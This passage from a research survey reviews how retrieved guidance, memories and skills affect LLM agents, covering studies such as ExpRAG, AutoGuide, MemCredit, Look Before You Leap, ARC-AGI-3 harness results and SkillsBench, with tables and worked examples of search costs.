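| 1 | Hard tasks | 33.9 | 39.9 |
| 1 | Easy tasks | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Both | 33.9 | 34.0 |
| 2 | Hard tasks | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| 2 | Easy tasks | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | Both | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| 4 | Hard tasks | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| 4 | Easy tasks | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| 4 | Both | 65.0 | 55.7 |

The contents of the knowledge base mattered far more than how often the harness searched it. The agent went from 0% to over 60% when the knowledge base held four runs of the right task types, but never passed 12% with runs of easy tasks.

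Searching at every step helped a little when all the stored runs were of hard tasks, but with a mixed knowledge base and four runs, it lowered the score by nine points. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that constantly replacing the runs confuses the agent, because its earlier actions stay in the prompt while the runs that led to them disappear. Searching at every step is also slower, since the model has to reprocess the prompt each time. But the two versions also differ in which texts they compare, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

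Searching by task description gave many stored runs exactly the same similarity score, so the agent saw a random selection of them.

Showing an agent runs of dissimilar tasks can also hurt its performance. In ScienceWorld, Llama 3.1 8B solved 6 of 64 hard tasks with no entries, 1 with one run of an easy task, 3 with two runs and 0 with four. These numbers are small, but three other models in the paper also did worse with four such runs than with none.

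### Training the model to use what it retrieves

Ferraz and colleagues then trained the models on easy tasks using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. When Ministral was trained without retrieved runs, it solved 34.4% of ALFWorld's hard tasks on its own and 67.2% when given two retrieved runs during the test. When its training examples had also contained retrieved runs, it solved 88.5%. Training with retrieved runs therefore made the model better at using them as a guide, and the improvement carried over to types of task it had never trained on.

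In these tests, the knowledge base contained expert runs of the same hard task types. The researchers also tried worse knowledge bases, without retraining the models. The table gives Ministral's success on hard tasks, averaged over three repeats.

| Knowledge base during the test | ALFWorld, ordinary training | ALFWorld, trained with entries | ScienceWorld, ordinary training | ScienceWorld, trained with entries |
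|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, all runs | 68.3 | 91.8 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| Hard tasks, five runs per type | 50.8 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| Easy tasks only | 29.5 | 41.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Empty | 31.1 | 30.6 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

Five relevant runs per task type were enough to keep most of the benefit, so a knowledge base doesn't have to be large. In ALFWorld, the model trained with entries could also learn from its own failures. All of its first attempts had failed, but with those attempts in the knowledge base, it solved 60.7% of the tasks on a second try.

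On ScienceWorld, with an empty knowledge base, the model trained with entries solved only 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 14.6% for the model trained in the ordinary way. With a knowledge base of runs on easy tasks, the model trained with entries solved 9.4%, still less than the untrained model's 15.6%. It had probably come to depend on a good example in the prompt. This kind of training therefore relies on the knowledge base covering the tasks the agent meets.

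### Describing the situation in words

Another way to avoid unsuitable entries is to store each one with the situation in which it applies. *AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this with two kinds of language-model call, one to describe a situation and one to write advice for it.

AutoGuide builds its knowledge base from pairs of runs at the same task, one better than the other. It finds the step where the two runs diverge, and a model describes the agent's situation at that point in a short phrase, such as "On the Reddit main page". The model then compares the runs and writes a guideline for that situation. The guideline here is to click the "Forums" link just above "Wiki" to reach a particular forum. The harness stores the guideline with the phrase as its key.

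During a new task, the model describes the current situation before every action, and the harness checks whether that description matches a stored key. If it does, the harness fetches the guidelines stored under that key, and a model picks the most suitable ones if there are too many. If no key matches, the agent gets no guidelines for that step. Plain similarity search, by contrast, returns the top $K$ entries however poorly they match, unless the developer adds a minimum score.

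The main comparison was with ExpeL, an earlier system that puts all its guidelines in the prompt at once. The table gives success rates for agents using GPT-3.5-turbo on ALFWorld and WebShop, and GPT-4-turbo on WebArena, where the test site was a working copy of Reddit.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | WebArena (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 54.5% | 30% | 8.0% |
| ExpeL, all guidelines at once | 59.0% | 35% | 21.8% |
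| AutoGuide | 79.1% | 46% | 47.1% |

In WebShop, ExpeL raised the success rate but lowered the average reward from 66.4 to 60.9, so irrelevant guidelines may have spoiled some purchases that would otherwise have been nearly right. Fu and colleagues show one run in which the ExpeL agent reasoned from guidelines that didn't apply to its situation and then acted wrongly. But the two systems also write their guidelines differently, so better selection may not explain the whole gap. These models are old, and a current one might be better at ignoring advice that doesn't apply.

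The method makes describing the page the difficult step. If the model describes the page wrongly, the harness will fetch the wrong guidelines, with no similarity score to indicate a poor match. Two websites could also both fit the description "on the main page" but have their links in different places.

### Separate stores for plans and actions

An agent planning a long task needs different help from one pressing a button. *Mobile-Agent-RAG*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, gives a system that operates a phone separate knowledge bases for planning and for actions such as button presses.

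The first holds plans. Each entry pairs a request with the steps a person took to carry it out. One request is to find the best ramen restaurant in the Chicago Loop and write a review summary in Notes, and the person's 12 steps begin with opening Maps and tapping the search bar. The harness searches these requests once, at the start, and gives the closest few to the part of the system that plans.

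The second holds single actions, with a separate collection for each app. Each entry consists of a small subtask such as "Tap the search icon", a screenshot, and the exact action, such as a tap at (313, 2636). Before each action, the harness searches only the current app's collection, so it can't retrieve a similarly worded entry from another app. It retrieves only the entry with the most similar subtask. Retrieving one entry makes sense here because two sets of coordinates can't be sensibly combined, whereas a planner can combine ideas from several plans.

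Compared with a similar system without these knowledge bases, success rose from 48% to 76% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 60% to 84% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent made more wrong and repeated taps without the action store, and it completed less of each task without the plan store, even when it had plenty of steps left.

These results come from favourable conditions. People wrote or checked the entries, and the plans came from the same 50-task benchmark as the test tasks, so a close match was very likely. The action entries also use coordinates from one screen, which would probably miss the icon on a phone with a different layout, even though the subtask would match perfectly.

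### Relevant entries that don't help

All these methods look for relevant entries, but a relevant entry may not be useful. An agent that already knows how to cool a mug gains nothing from an entry on cooling mugs. *MemComposer* (2026) describes a case where the entry most similar to the task omits a permissions problem, while a less similar entry leads the agent to succeed.

Finding relevant skills may not help an agent complete more tasks. In *SkillRet*, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) trained an embedding model to find public skills that fit a request. On a measure of how near the top the right skills appear, the small version scored 81.1 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for the best general-purpose model. They then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, using their model to retrieve up to three skills per task. The success rate was 65.8%, compared with 65.5% without any skills, though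 the average cost per attempt fell by 10%. Perhaps the skills were on the right topic but contained little information that a strong model lacked.

Useful information can also look unrelated to the request. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with a nut allergy who asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour, but the request never mentions nuts. Across 125 such requests, a standard embedding model never ranked the needed memory first, while a language model that judged each memory's usefulness did so 84.8% of the time. These were memories of conversations rather than environments, but a search for "install the package" could miss a warning about permissions in the same way.

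### Measuring usefulness by replay

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, measured usefulness more directly. They took an agent partway through an ALFWorld task and had it choose its next action with a particular memory in the prompt. Then they restored the same state and had it choose again without that memory. The memory's utility is the difference in the expected quality of the decision:

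$$U_\pi(m_i; s_t, S) = \mathbb{E}[Q \mid s_t, S \cup \{m_i\}, \pi_\theta] - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid s_t, S, \pi_\theta]$$

Here $m_i$ is the memory, $s_t$ the state, $S$ the other memories in the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ the agent's model and $Q$ the quality of its decision. A memory's utility therefore depends on which other memories are in the prompt. If two memories contain the same fact, removing either one may leave $Q$ unchanged, even when the fact is essential.

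Of 1,041 such interventions across 45 tasks, 86.9% made no measurable difference. Memories were most useful just after a failure, when their average utility was 0.176, compared with 0.029 at other times. A memory's similarity to the situation had almost no rank correlation with its utility (−0.011).

The first figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the score was very coarse. An action earned +1 if it completed the task at that step, −1 if it was invalid or repeated an earlier failure, and 0 otherwise. A memory that sent the agent to the right cabinet instead of the wrong one would count as making no difference, since both moves are valid and neither completes the task.

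The near-zero correlation combines two weak relationships in opposite directions, −0.191 in a subset covering 11 tasks and +0.135 in a broader one covering 44. A strong correlation was also hard to reach because so many utilities were exactly zero. The researchers' own predictor of utility, trained on these interventions, reached only 0.220.

That modest predictor still improved the agent. MemCredit uses similarity to collect candidates, then repeatedly adds the memory with the highest predicted utility per token, and stops when no remaining memory seems likely to help or fit. The table compares it with two kinds of relevance search and with MemArbiter, an earlier system that chooses memories by fixed rules. All of them used Qwen3.6-27B.

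| Method | ALFWorld success, 500 tokens of memory | ALFWorld success, 750 tokens | WebShop score | WebShop memory tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.7% | 81.3% | 0.407 | 597 |
| Embedding similarity | 71.6% | 83.6% | 0.451 | 597 |
| MemArbiter | 82.8% | 85.8% | 0.586 | 428 |
| MemCredit | 86.6% | 90.3% | 0.612 | 152 |

MemCredit's advantage over relevance search is large when space is tight and shrinks as space grows, which is expected if the main problem is useless memories crowding out useful ones. Mixing similarity back into the final score lowered performance. With 500 tokens, a version that weighted similarity and predicted utility equally succeeded on 78.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 84.3% for the same predictor alone. The lead over MemArbiter is less certain, because repeated runs of the same method varied by up to three points. With GPT-5.4, BM25 did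 slightly better than MemCredit when the agent had 50 steps.

Guo and colleagues studied memories from earlier in the same run, such as a failed command or a user request, so their results bear only indirectly on a knowledge base shared between tasks. Every memory already came from the right environment and task, which left little for similarity to narrow down. In ExpRAG, where the stored runs came from many tasks, having runs of the right type made the difference between 7% and 63%. I think similarity is good at finding entries of the right type, but much less good at choosing among them.

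Some systems for shared knowledge bases already divide the work this way. *MemRL* (2026) first discards every entry below a minimum similarity, then ranks the rest by

$$\text{score}_i = (1 - \lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}}_i + \lambda\,\hat{Q}_i$$

where $\hat{Q}_i$ is a learned estimate of how useful entry $i$ has been in the past and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. *MemQ* (2026) uses a similar pair of stages. In both systems, if no entry is similar enough, the agent acts without any. *UpliftMem* (2026) goes further and estimates the value of a whole set of entries compared with using none, which can account for entries that repeat or contradict each other.

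Including past usefulness in the formula doesn't solve the mug problem, however, because $\hat{Q}_i$ is a single number for each entry and doesn't change with the goal. The entry on heating a mug may have worked every time an agent needed a hot mug. If it has the same past usefulness as the tomato entry, the formula still ranks it first.

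## How does retrieved guidance change what the agent explores?

An entry in the prompt can change an agent's exploration in three ways. It can reorder what the agent tries, so that the agent goes to the coffee machine before the cabinets. It can rule something out, so that the agent never opens the cabinets. Or it can predict what an action will do, so that the agent carries the mug to the fridge without first trying the cool command where it stands.

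The same sentence can have more than one of these effects, depending on how strictly the agent interprets it. An agent might treat "Mugs tend to be near the coffee machine" as a place to start, or as a reason to look nowhere else. The difference hardly matters if the entry is right, but if it is wrong, the first reading wastes some steps, while the second may mean the agent never finds the mug.

### Twelve places to look

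Suppose an object is in one of 12 places, all equally likely, and a visit to a place shows for certain whether the object is there. An agent that searches blindly, without visiting any place twice, is equally likely to find it on any visit from the first to the twelfth. On average the search takes

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + 12}{12} = 6.5 \text{ visits}$$

Now give the agent a tip about one place, which is right with probability $p$. The agent goes there first. If the tip is right, the search takes one visit. If it is wrong, the agent has used one visit and has 11 places left, which take another 6 visits on average, so the total is 7. The overall average is

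$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot 7 = 7 - 6p$$

A tip that is always right shortens the search by 5.5 visits on average, while one that is always wrong adds half a visit. A place picked at random would be right one time in 12, for which the formula gives 6.5 visits, the same as blind search. A tip is therefore worth following if it is more likely to be right than a random guess. Even an old entry that is right a third of the time brings the average down to 5 visits.

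A different tip might rule out six of the twelve places. If the tip is right, searching the other six takes 3.5 visits on average. If it is wrong, the agent never finds the object, because it doesn't search the places the tip ruled out.

The agent could use the same tip more cautiously by searching the six favoured places first and then the other six. If the tip is wrong, the agent makes 6 fruitless visits and then an average of 3.5 more. If the tip is right with probability $q$, the search takes $9.5 - 6q$ visits on average, which is fewer than blind search takes whenever $q$ is above one half.

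| What the agent does | Average visits if the tip is right | Average visits if the tip is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tip | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Looks in the suggested place first | 1 | 7 |
| Searches six favoured places, then the rest | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Searches only the six favoured places | 3.5 | Never finds it |

The last two agents behave identically for the first six visits and differ only in whether they then go back to the places they had set aside.

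Bad tips are often more harmful than they are in this example. A wrong visit here wastes one step and does no damage, whereas a wrong command on a real computer might delete a file. A bad entry can also contain a whole procedure, so the agent may waste ten steps before it notices the mistake.

A wrong prediction can also spoil the search. Suppose an entry leads the agent to expect to see a drawer's contents as soon as it arrives, but the drawers in this room are closed. The agent visits the right drawer, sees nothing and crosses it off. After 12 visits it has found nothing and has no particular reason to recheck that drawer. A correct prediction can save a lot of exploration, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped experimenting in DiG-bench once it had the rules. But a prediction also affects how the agent interprets everything it sees, so a wrong one is harder to notice than an empty shelf.

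### Mixing stored actions with the agent's own

Most harnesses leave it to the model to decide how far to follow an entry. The World Knowledge Model, a system from 2024, made that decision explicit. It searched a store of states from earlier runs for those resembling the current one and counted which actions had come next. It then combined those frequencies with the agent's own action probabilities:

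$$P(a) = \gamma\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + (1 - \gamma)\,P_{\text{stored}}(a)$$

The agent took the action with the highest combined probability. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, set how much its own judgement counted.

In an invented example with $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent is holding a mug it has to cool. In ten similar stored states, the next move was to the fridge nine times and to the sink once.

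| Next move | Agent's own probability | Stored frequency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Cabinet | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sink | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

On its own, the agent would have gone to the cabinet, but the stored runs lead it to the fridge instead. They reorder the agent's options without ruling out the cabinet, which keeps a probability of 0.25 although no stored run went there. The formula rules out the cabinet only if $\gamma$ is zero.

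Now suppose the agent finds that the fridge in this environment doesn't work. Its own probability for the fridge drops to 0, and the other two rise in proportion, to about 0.71 and 0.29. The combined figures are then 0.45 for the fridge, 0.36 for the cabinet and 0.19 for the sink, so the agent goes back to the broken fridge. It would go elsewhere only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.56 or the failure changed which stored states the search returned.

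With a fixed weight, then, a bad tip that would otherwise only change the order of exploration can keep the agent in a loop. In the 12-place example, a bad tip did little harm because the agent dropped it after one visit. A mixture like this one doesn't drop bad tips, because the stored frequencies don't respond to what the agent has just learned.

### The case for looking first

An agent doesn't have to rely on advice from elsewhere. It could look around the new environment before starting on the task, and write its own. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, argue that agents often fail in unfamiliar environments through "premature exploitation", which means acting on expectations from training before learning enough about the place. Their alternative, explore-then-act, works as follows:

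1. The agent enters the environment without a task and takes a limited number of actions, just to see what happens.
2. It writes a summary of what it found, such as the layout, what it can do with each object, which conditions an action needs, and what failed.
3. The harness adds this summary to the prompt and gives the agent its task.

The model receives the summary in the same way as a retrieved entry. But the summary comes from the environment the agent is about to work in, so it should match that environment.

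To measure how well an agent explores, the researchers read a list of checkpoints out of the simulator's internal state. A checkpoint is a location, an object or an action that works on something, such as opening a drawer. Coverage is the share of these $M$ checkpoints that appear in the exploration run $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau]$ is 1 if the agent reached or observed checkpoint $c_i$, and 0 if it didn't. A program checks this by matching text, so no model has to judge the exploration.

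Ye and colleagues let several models explore ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft (a crafting game with hidden recipes) for up to 100 steps. They then gave each model's summary to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which carried out the tasks. The table shows averages over the three environments.

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
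| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Thorough notes helped and thin notes did slight harm, even though all described the right environment. Notes written after only ten steps in ALFWorld also lowered success. Coverage doesn't fully explain these results, because among the three weak explorers, the one with the lowest coverage did the least harm. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a summary is accurate or well written.

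All the explorers had the same prompt, which told them to execute actions instead of assuming their effects, and to trust what they observed over what they expected. The small models still found fewer than a third of the checkpoints, so general advice on how to explore was evidently not enough for them.

In one case study, similar to the mug task at the start of this report, an agent has to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. An agent with thorough notes did this in seven commands. Another agent, whose notes contained no observations, searched the kitchen at length before finding the mug. It then typed the correct cooling command while standing away from the fridge, got the response "Nothing happens", and repeated the command until it reached the limit of 100 steps. The thorough notes recorded that the environment gives no reason when an action is invalid, and that the agent must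 be next to an object to use it. But the two agents had also been trained differently, so the notes may not fully explain the difference.

### What looking first costs

The agents that explored first got up to 100 more actions than the agents that started directly on the task. Ye and colleagues measured success, not the total number of actions, so their results don't show that exploring first is efficient.

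The 12-place example suggests when looking first is worthwhile. Visiting all 12 places and then going straight to the object takes 13 visits, twice the average for blind search. But if the agent has to find several objects, one after another, it needs only one tour. Finding $k$ objects takes $12 + k$ visits with a tour and an average of $6.5k$ without one, so the tour saves visits when there are three or more objects. This assumes that the objects stay put and that the blind searcher remembers nothing between searches. For a single task, looking first is worthwhile mainly when it prevents a failure, as it may have done with the mug. Ye and colleagues also point out that many real environments are too large to explore fully beforehand.

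Training can make exploration more productive, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent only for completing tasks, made it worse in this study. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. When a model trained only on task rewards was placed in a bedroom without a task, it typed "done" as its first command and wrote a summary of what is true of households in general. A model also rewarded for coverage during training took 49 steps in the same room and found 87% of the checkpoints.

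The best training mixture had five practice runs rewarded for the task for every one rewarded for coverage. With task rewards alone, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 73.9% of tasks when it started directly. With the mixture, it succeeded on 77.2% when it started directly and 79.5% when it explored first, so more than half of the improvement came without an exploration phase. Among failed ALFWorld runs, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4% with task rewards alone to 24.9% with the mixture, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20.1%. The agent seems to have learned to react to what it saw while working, which may be more useful than a separate exploration phase.

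The same study tested models on changed versions of ALFWorld. One version moved the objects, which makes advice about where to look wrong. Another changed the conditions an action needs, for instance by closing a container that is normally open, which makes predictions wrong. A third added similar objects as distractions. The model trained only on tasks did much worse in the changed versions. Performance dropped least for the model that had learned to explore and looked around first. The models' habits came from training, not from a knowledge base, but an outdated entry would mislead an agent in the same way.

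### Do agents look too little, or forget what they saw?

If an agent does badly in a new environment, it may have failed to find the relevant facts or failed to recall them. A better knowledge base can only help with the second problem, unless somebody else has already found the facts. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Task2Quiz, a method meant to separate the two problems. Agents first carried out 224 tasks, chosen so that together they led through every reachable room in 30 text-based worlds. They then answered 1,967 quiz questions about those worlds, such as where an object is, which key fits a lock, and whether a box is locked.

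GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks but answered only half of the questions correctly. It scored 63% on the location of objects, which an agent can often learn from a single observation, and 36% on hidden properties. For example, an agent can find out that a box is locked only by trying to open it, and a task may never require that. Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration limits agents more than retrieval from memory does.

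The evidence for this is indirect, and the scoring makes it weaker. The quiz counts a question as unanswerable if the agent never had the chance to observe the fact, and doesn't penalize the agent for not knowing it. This rule should remove most of the effect of poor exploration from the scores. A low score on hidden properties could then mean that agents forgot what they had seen, or that they gave a definite answer about a box they had never touched. The second would be a serious problem for retrieved guidance, because an agent that doesn't know which facts it has checked can't tell when an entry needs checking.

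The rule may also explain why Qwen3-32B had the highest quiz scores even though it completed the fewest tasks (34%). When an agent sees less of a world, "can't know" is the right answer to more of the questions.

Retrieval also mattered more in this study than the conclusion suggests. Three of the models worked either with their full history in the prompt or with one of three memory systems, which store extracts and retrieve some of them. Every memory system lowered the share of completed tasks, by between 7 and 22 percentage points. The differences were smaller on the quiz, where one memory system, A-MEM, did slightly better than the full history with two models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the memory systems discard details the agent needs later. Poor choices about what to store and retrieve therefore reduced task completion considerably, regardless of what the agents had failed to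 explore.

### Solutions in plain sight

The argument for looking first depends on agents using what they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting the complete solution to a task in the agent's environment. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's starting folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated apps for email, notes and calendars, it was a command listed in the help text with a note that it returns the complete solution.

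The researchers counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent then did anything with it, such as opening the file. Both columns show the share of all runs, as a range across three models.

| Benchmark | Agent saw the solution | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

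The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b in AppWorld, where the command appeared in 97.5% of its runs but the model called it in only 0.5%. With the solution available, its success rate rose by only 2.6 points in AppWorld, compared with 11.4 points in Terminal-Bench, where it used the solution more often.

An agent might deliberately ignore such a file because it could be a trap or using it could count as cheating. To check this, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning from runs where the agents saw the solution but didn't use it. The reasoning didn't mention the solution. Agents also used the solution more when they had more time to reason. In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 18% of the runs where it saw one at the lowest reasoning setting, and in 46% at the highest. Deliberate avoidance probably wouldn't produce this increase. The models tested were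 gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. A newer model with more training against shortcuts might well avoid the file on purpose, and the test would then measure something else.

Where the information appears makes a large difference. When the researchers put the solution in the user's prompt or in the agent's first reasoning step, agents used it in their plans and solved far more tasks. Retrieved guidance usually arrives in the prompt too, so an agent may readily use an old entry and overlook a new observation that contradicts it. The experiment didn't test such conflicts, but the result is consistent with experience-following, the tendency of agents to copy the actions of a retrieved record whose task resembles their own. The result may also partly explain why explore-then-act works, since that method puts the agent's findings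 in the prompt before the task begins.

Several changes made agents more attentive. An instruction to explore before acting raised success by an average of about 2.6 points even on the ordinary benchmarks, which had no planted solutions. Agents with only a command line used the planted solutions more often than agents that also had a file-editing tool. The tool still improved overall success, so an agent can do better at a task while paying less attention to its surroundings. Engländer and colleagues also tried three training methods, one of which used practice runs where files disappeared and came back, but none increased the use of the solutions. Even with the best settings, agents in most runs ignored what they had seen.

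### Games without instructions

Stored knowledge should help least in an environment that nobody has described. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based visual games, comes close to this. The games have no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps the games used for scoring hidden, so a knowledge base can't hold entries about them. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, so wasteful exploration lowers it.

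In early results on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So the strongest models can explore an unknown game very efficiently, and the poor exploration that Ye, Liu and their colleagues observed in earlier models is not a fixed limit.

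These scores depend heavily on what the harness preserves between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. A second harness, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with December 2026 results for the other models, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

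| Model | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

For the three models with both scores, preserved reasoning scored between 30 and 48 points higher than notes. Scores also varied much less with preserved reasoning. When ARC Prize varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned, from medium to the maximum, its score ranged from 38.6% to 62.7% with notes and from 98.4% to 99.9% with preserved reasoning.

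OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an agent struggles when it loses its earlier reasoning. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize later found gaps in the same direction.

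Knowledge from earlier in the same game helps a great deal, though knowledge from other games may help little here. GPT-6 Astra's notes were mostly a compact model of the game, with the mechanics written as logical rules and an invented shorthand for the current state and the controls. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a line from one game, "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which records the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. Of the three effects, notes like these mainly help with prediction, because they let the model work out the result of a move without using an action.

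Other successful systems keep a fuller record and use code to access it. The winning entry in the contest's paper track, by Alexis Fox and others, lets the model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did. Halfway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs was leading with a small open model that plays by writing and running programs. Tufa Labs went on to win with 72.56%.

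Agents tend to stop exploring once a strategy partly works, as in GemForge. But even knowledge from the previous level can be out of date, because new levels often add or change a rule. In ARC-AGI-3, a wrong prediction usually becomes apparent within a few moves. In the game with mirrored controls, for example, the agent can see the markers move apart when it expected them to meet. A household simulator that returns only "Nothing happens" gives the agent much less information.

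## How much does retrieved guidance improve results?

To find out whether entries help, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with the entries and once without. In this paired test the model, harness and task stay fixed, so the difference in success rate is the effect of the entries:

$$\Delta = P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}$$

An agent that goes from 90% to 95% has removed half of its failures, while one that goes from 10% to 15% has removed an eighteenth of them. For this reason, some researchers also report the normalized gain, which is the share of earlier failures that the entries turned into successes:

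$$g = \frac{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}{1 - P_{\text{without}}}$$

The measured improvement depends heavily on whether a person or the agent chose the entries. If a person picked the right entry for each task, the test measures how useful a good entry is once the agent has it, while a test in which the agent had to find entries itself also measures how well it searches.

### Skills as a format

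Most of the recent tests use skills. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start of a session, the harness puts only the names and descriptions in the prompt. The model loads a skill's instructions only if it judges from these that the skill applies, so it can miss a useful skill without reading it.

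Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of skills, define a skill as four parts:

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

$C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is the procedure, $T$ determines when the procedure is finished, and $R$ is the interface through which an agent calls it. Unlike a skill, a tool performs a single operation, and a plan serves a single task. In the SKILL.md format, $C$ is usually little more than the short description, from which the model has to judge whether the skill applies.

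In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 2 million public skills, although some appear in more than one source. Their January 2026 count was 37,000. Most skills are short, with a median of about 1,200 tokens of instructions, and 60% consist of a single file.

### Expert skills on 87 tasks

SkillsBench applies the paired test to skills. The latest version has 87 tasks, such as analysing river data or scheduling a factory, across 8 fields. Each task comes with skills that people selected for it, and a program checks the result. The agent finds the skills in a folder, and the task instructions don't mention them. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairs of model and harness, running each task three times in each condition, for 9,396 runs in total.

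With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, with a normalized gain of 25.5%. Every model-harness pair improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness scored highest with skills, at 67.3%, up from 51.5% without them. The gain also varied by harness, with Claude Opus 4.7 improving by 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands.

| Field | Gain in points | No skills | Expert skills | Tasks |
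|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

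Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where models saw few examples of the procedure in training. That fits the smaller gains in software and mathematics, where models have seen many examples. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Without skills, agents scored lowest in finance, yet they gained less than average there when given skills.

Much of the improvement comes from a few tasks. In one, the agent analyses hedge funds' holdings from filings with the US securities regulator. No run succeeded without skills, and 68.5% succeeded with a skill that described the filing format and how to look up a fund. The ten tasks that improved most gained 67 points on average and account for 46% of the benchmark's total gain. The other 77 tasks gained about 10 points on average. Skills lowered the score on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 points.

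Tasks whose skills had compact or standard documentation gained about 20 points, while those with the longest documentation gained only 0.7. However, the longest group had only five tasks, and nobody tried a long and a short skill on the same task, so those five may be harder to help with.

### Skills the agent wrote itself

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. An agent first studied the task and wrote skills without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills. Scores were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

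Bad advice probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The researchers examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the new skills. If that was typical, those agents should have scored about the same as agents without skills, so something else in the set-up may have lowered their scores. Jiang and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the benchmark, give a drop of only 1.3 points.

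Models can produce good skills with a better method than ordinary self-writing. On 83 of the tasks, *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 45.5% with no skills, 42.9% with ordinary self-written skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with skills optimised automatically by its own method.

These totals aren't directly comparable with the ones above. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the instructions, skills or environments of some SkillsBench tasks changed between versions. The number of tasks also varies between accounts. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) notes that the NeurIPS conference abstract gives 84 tasks.

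### Why 16.6 points is an optimistic figure

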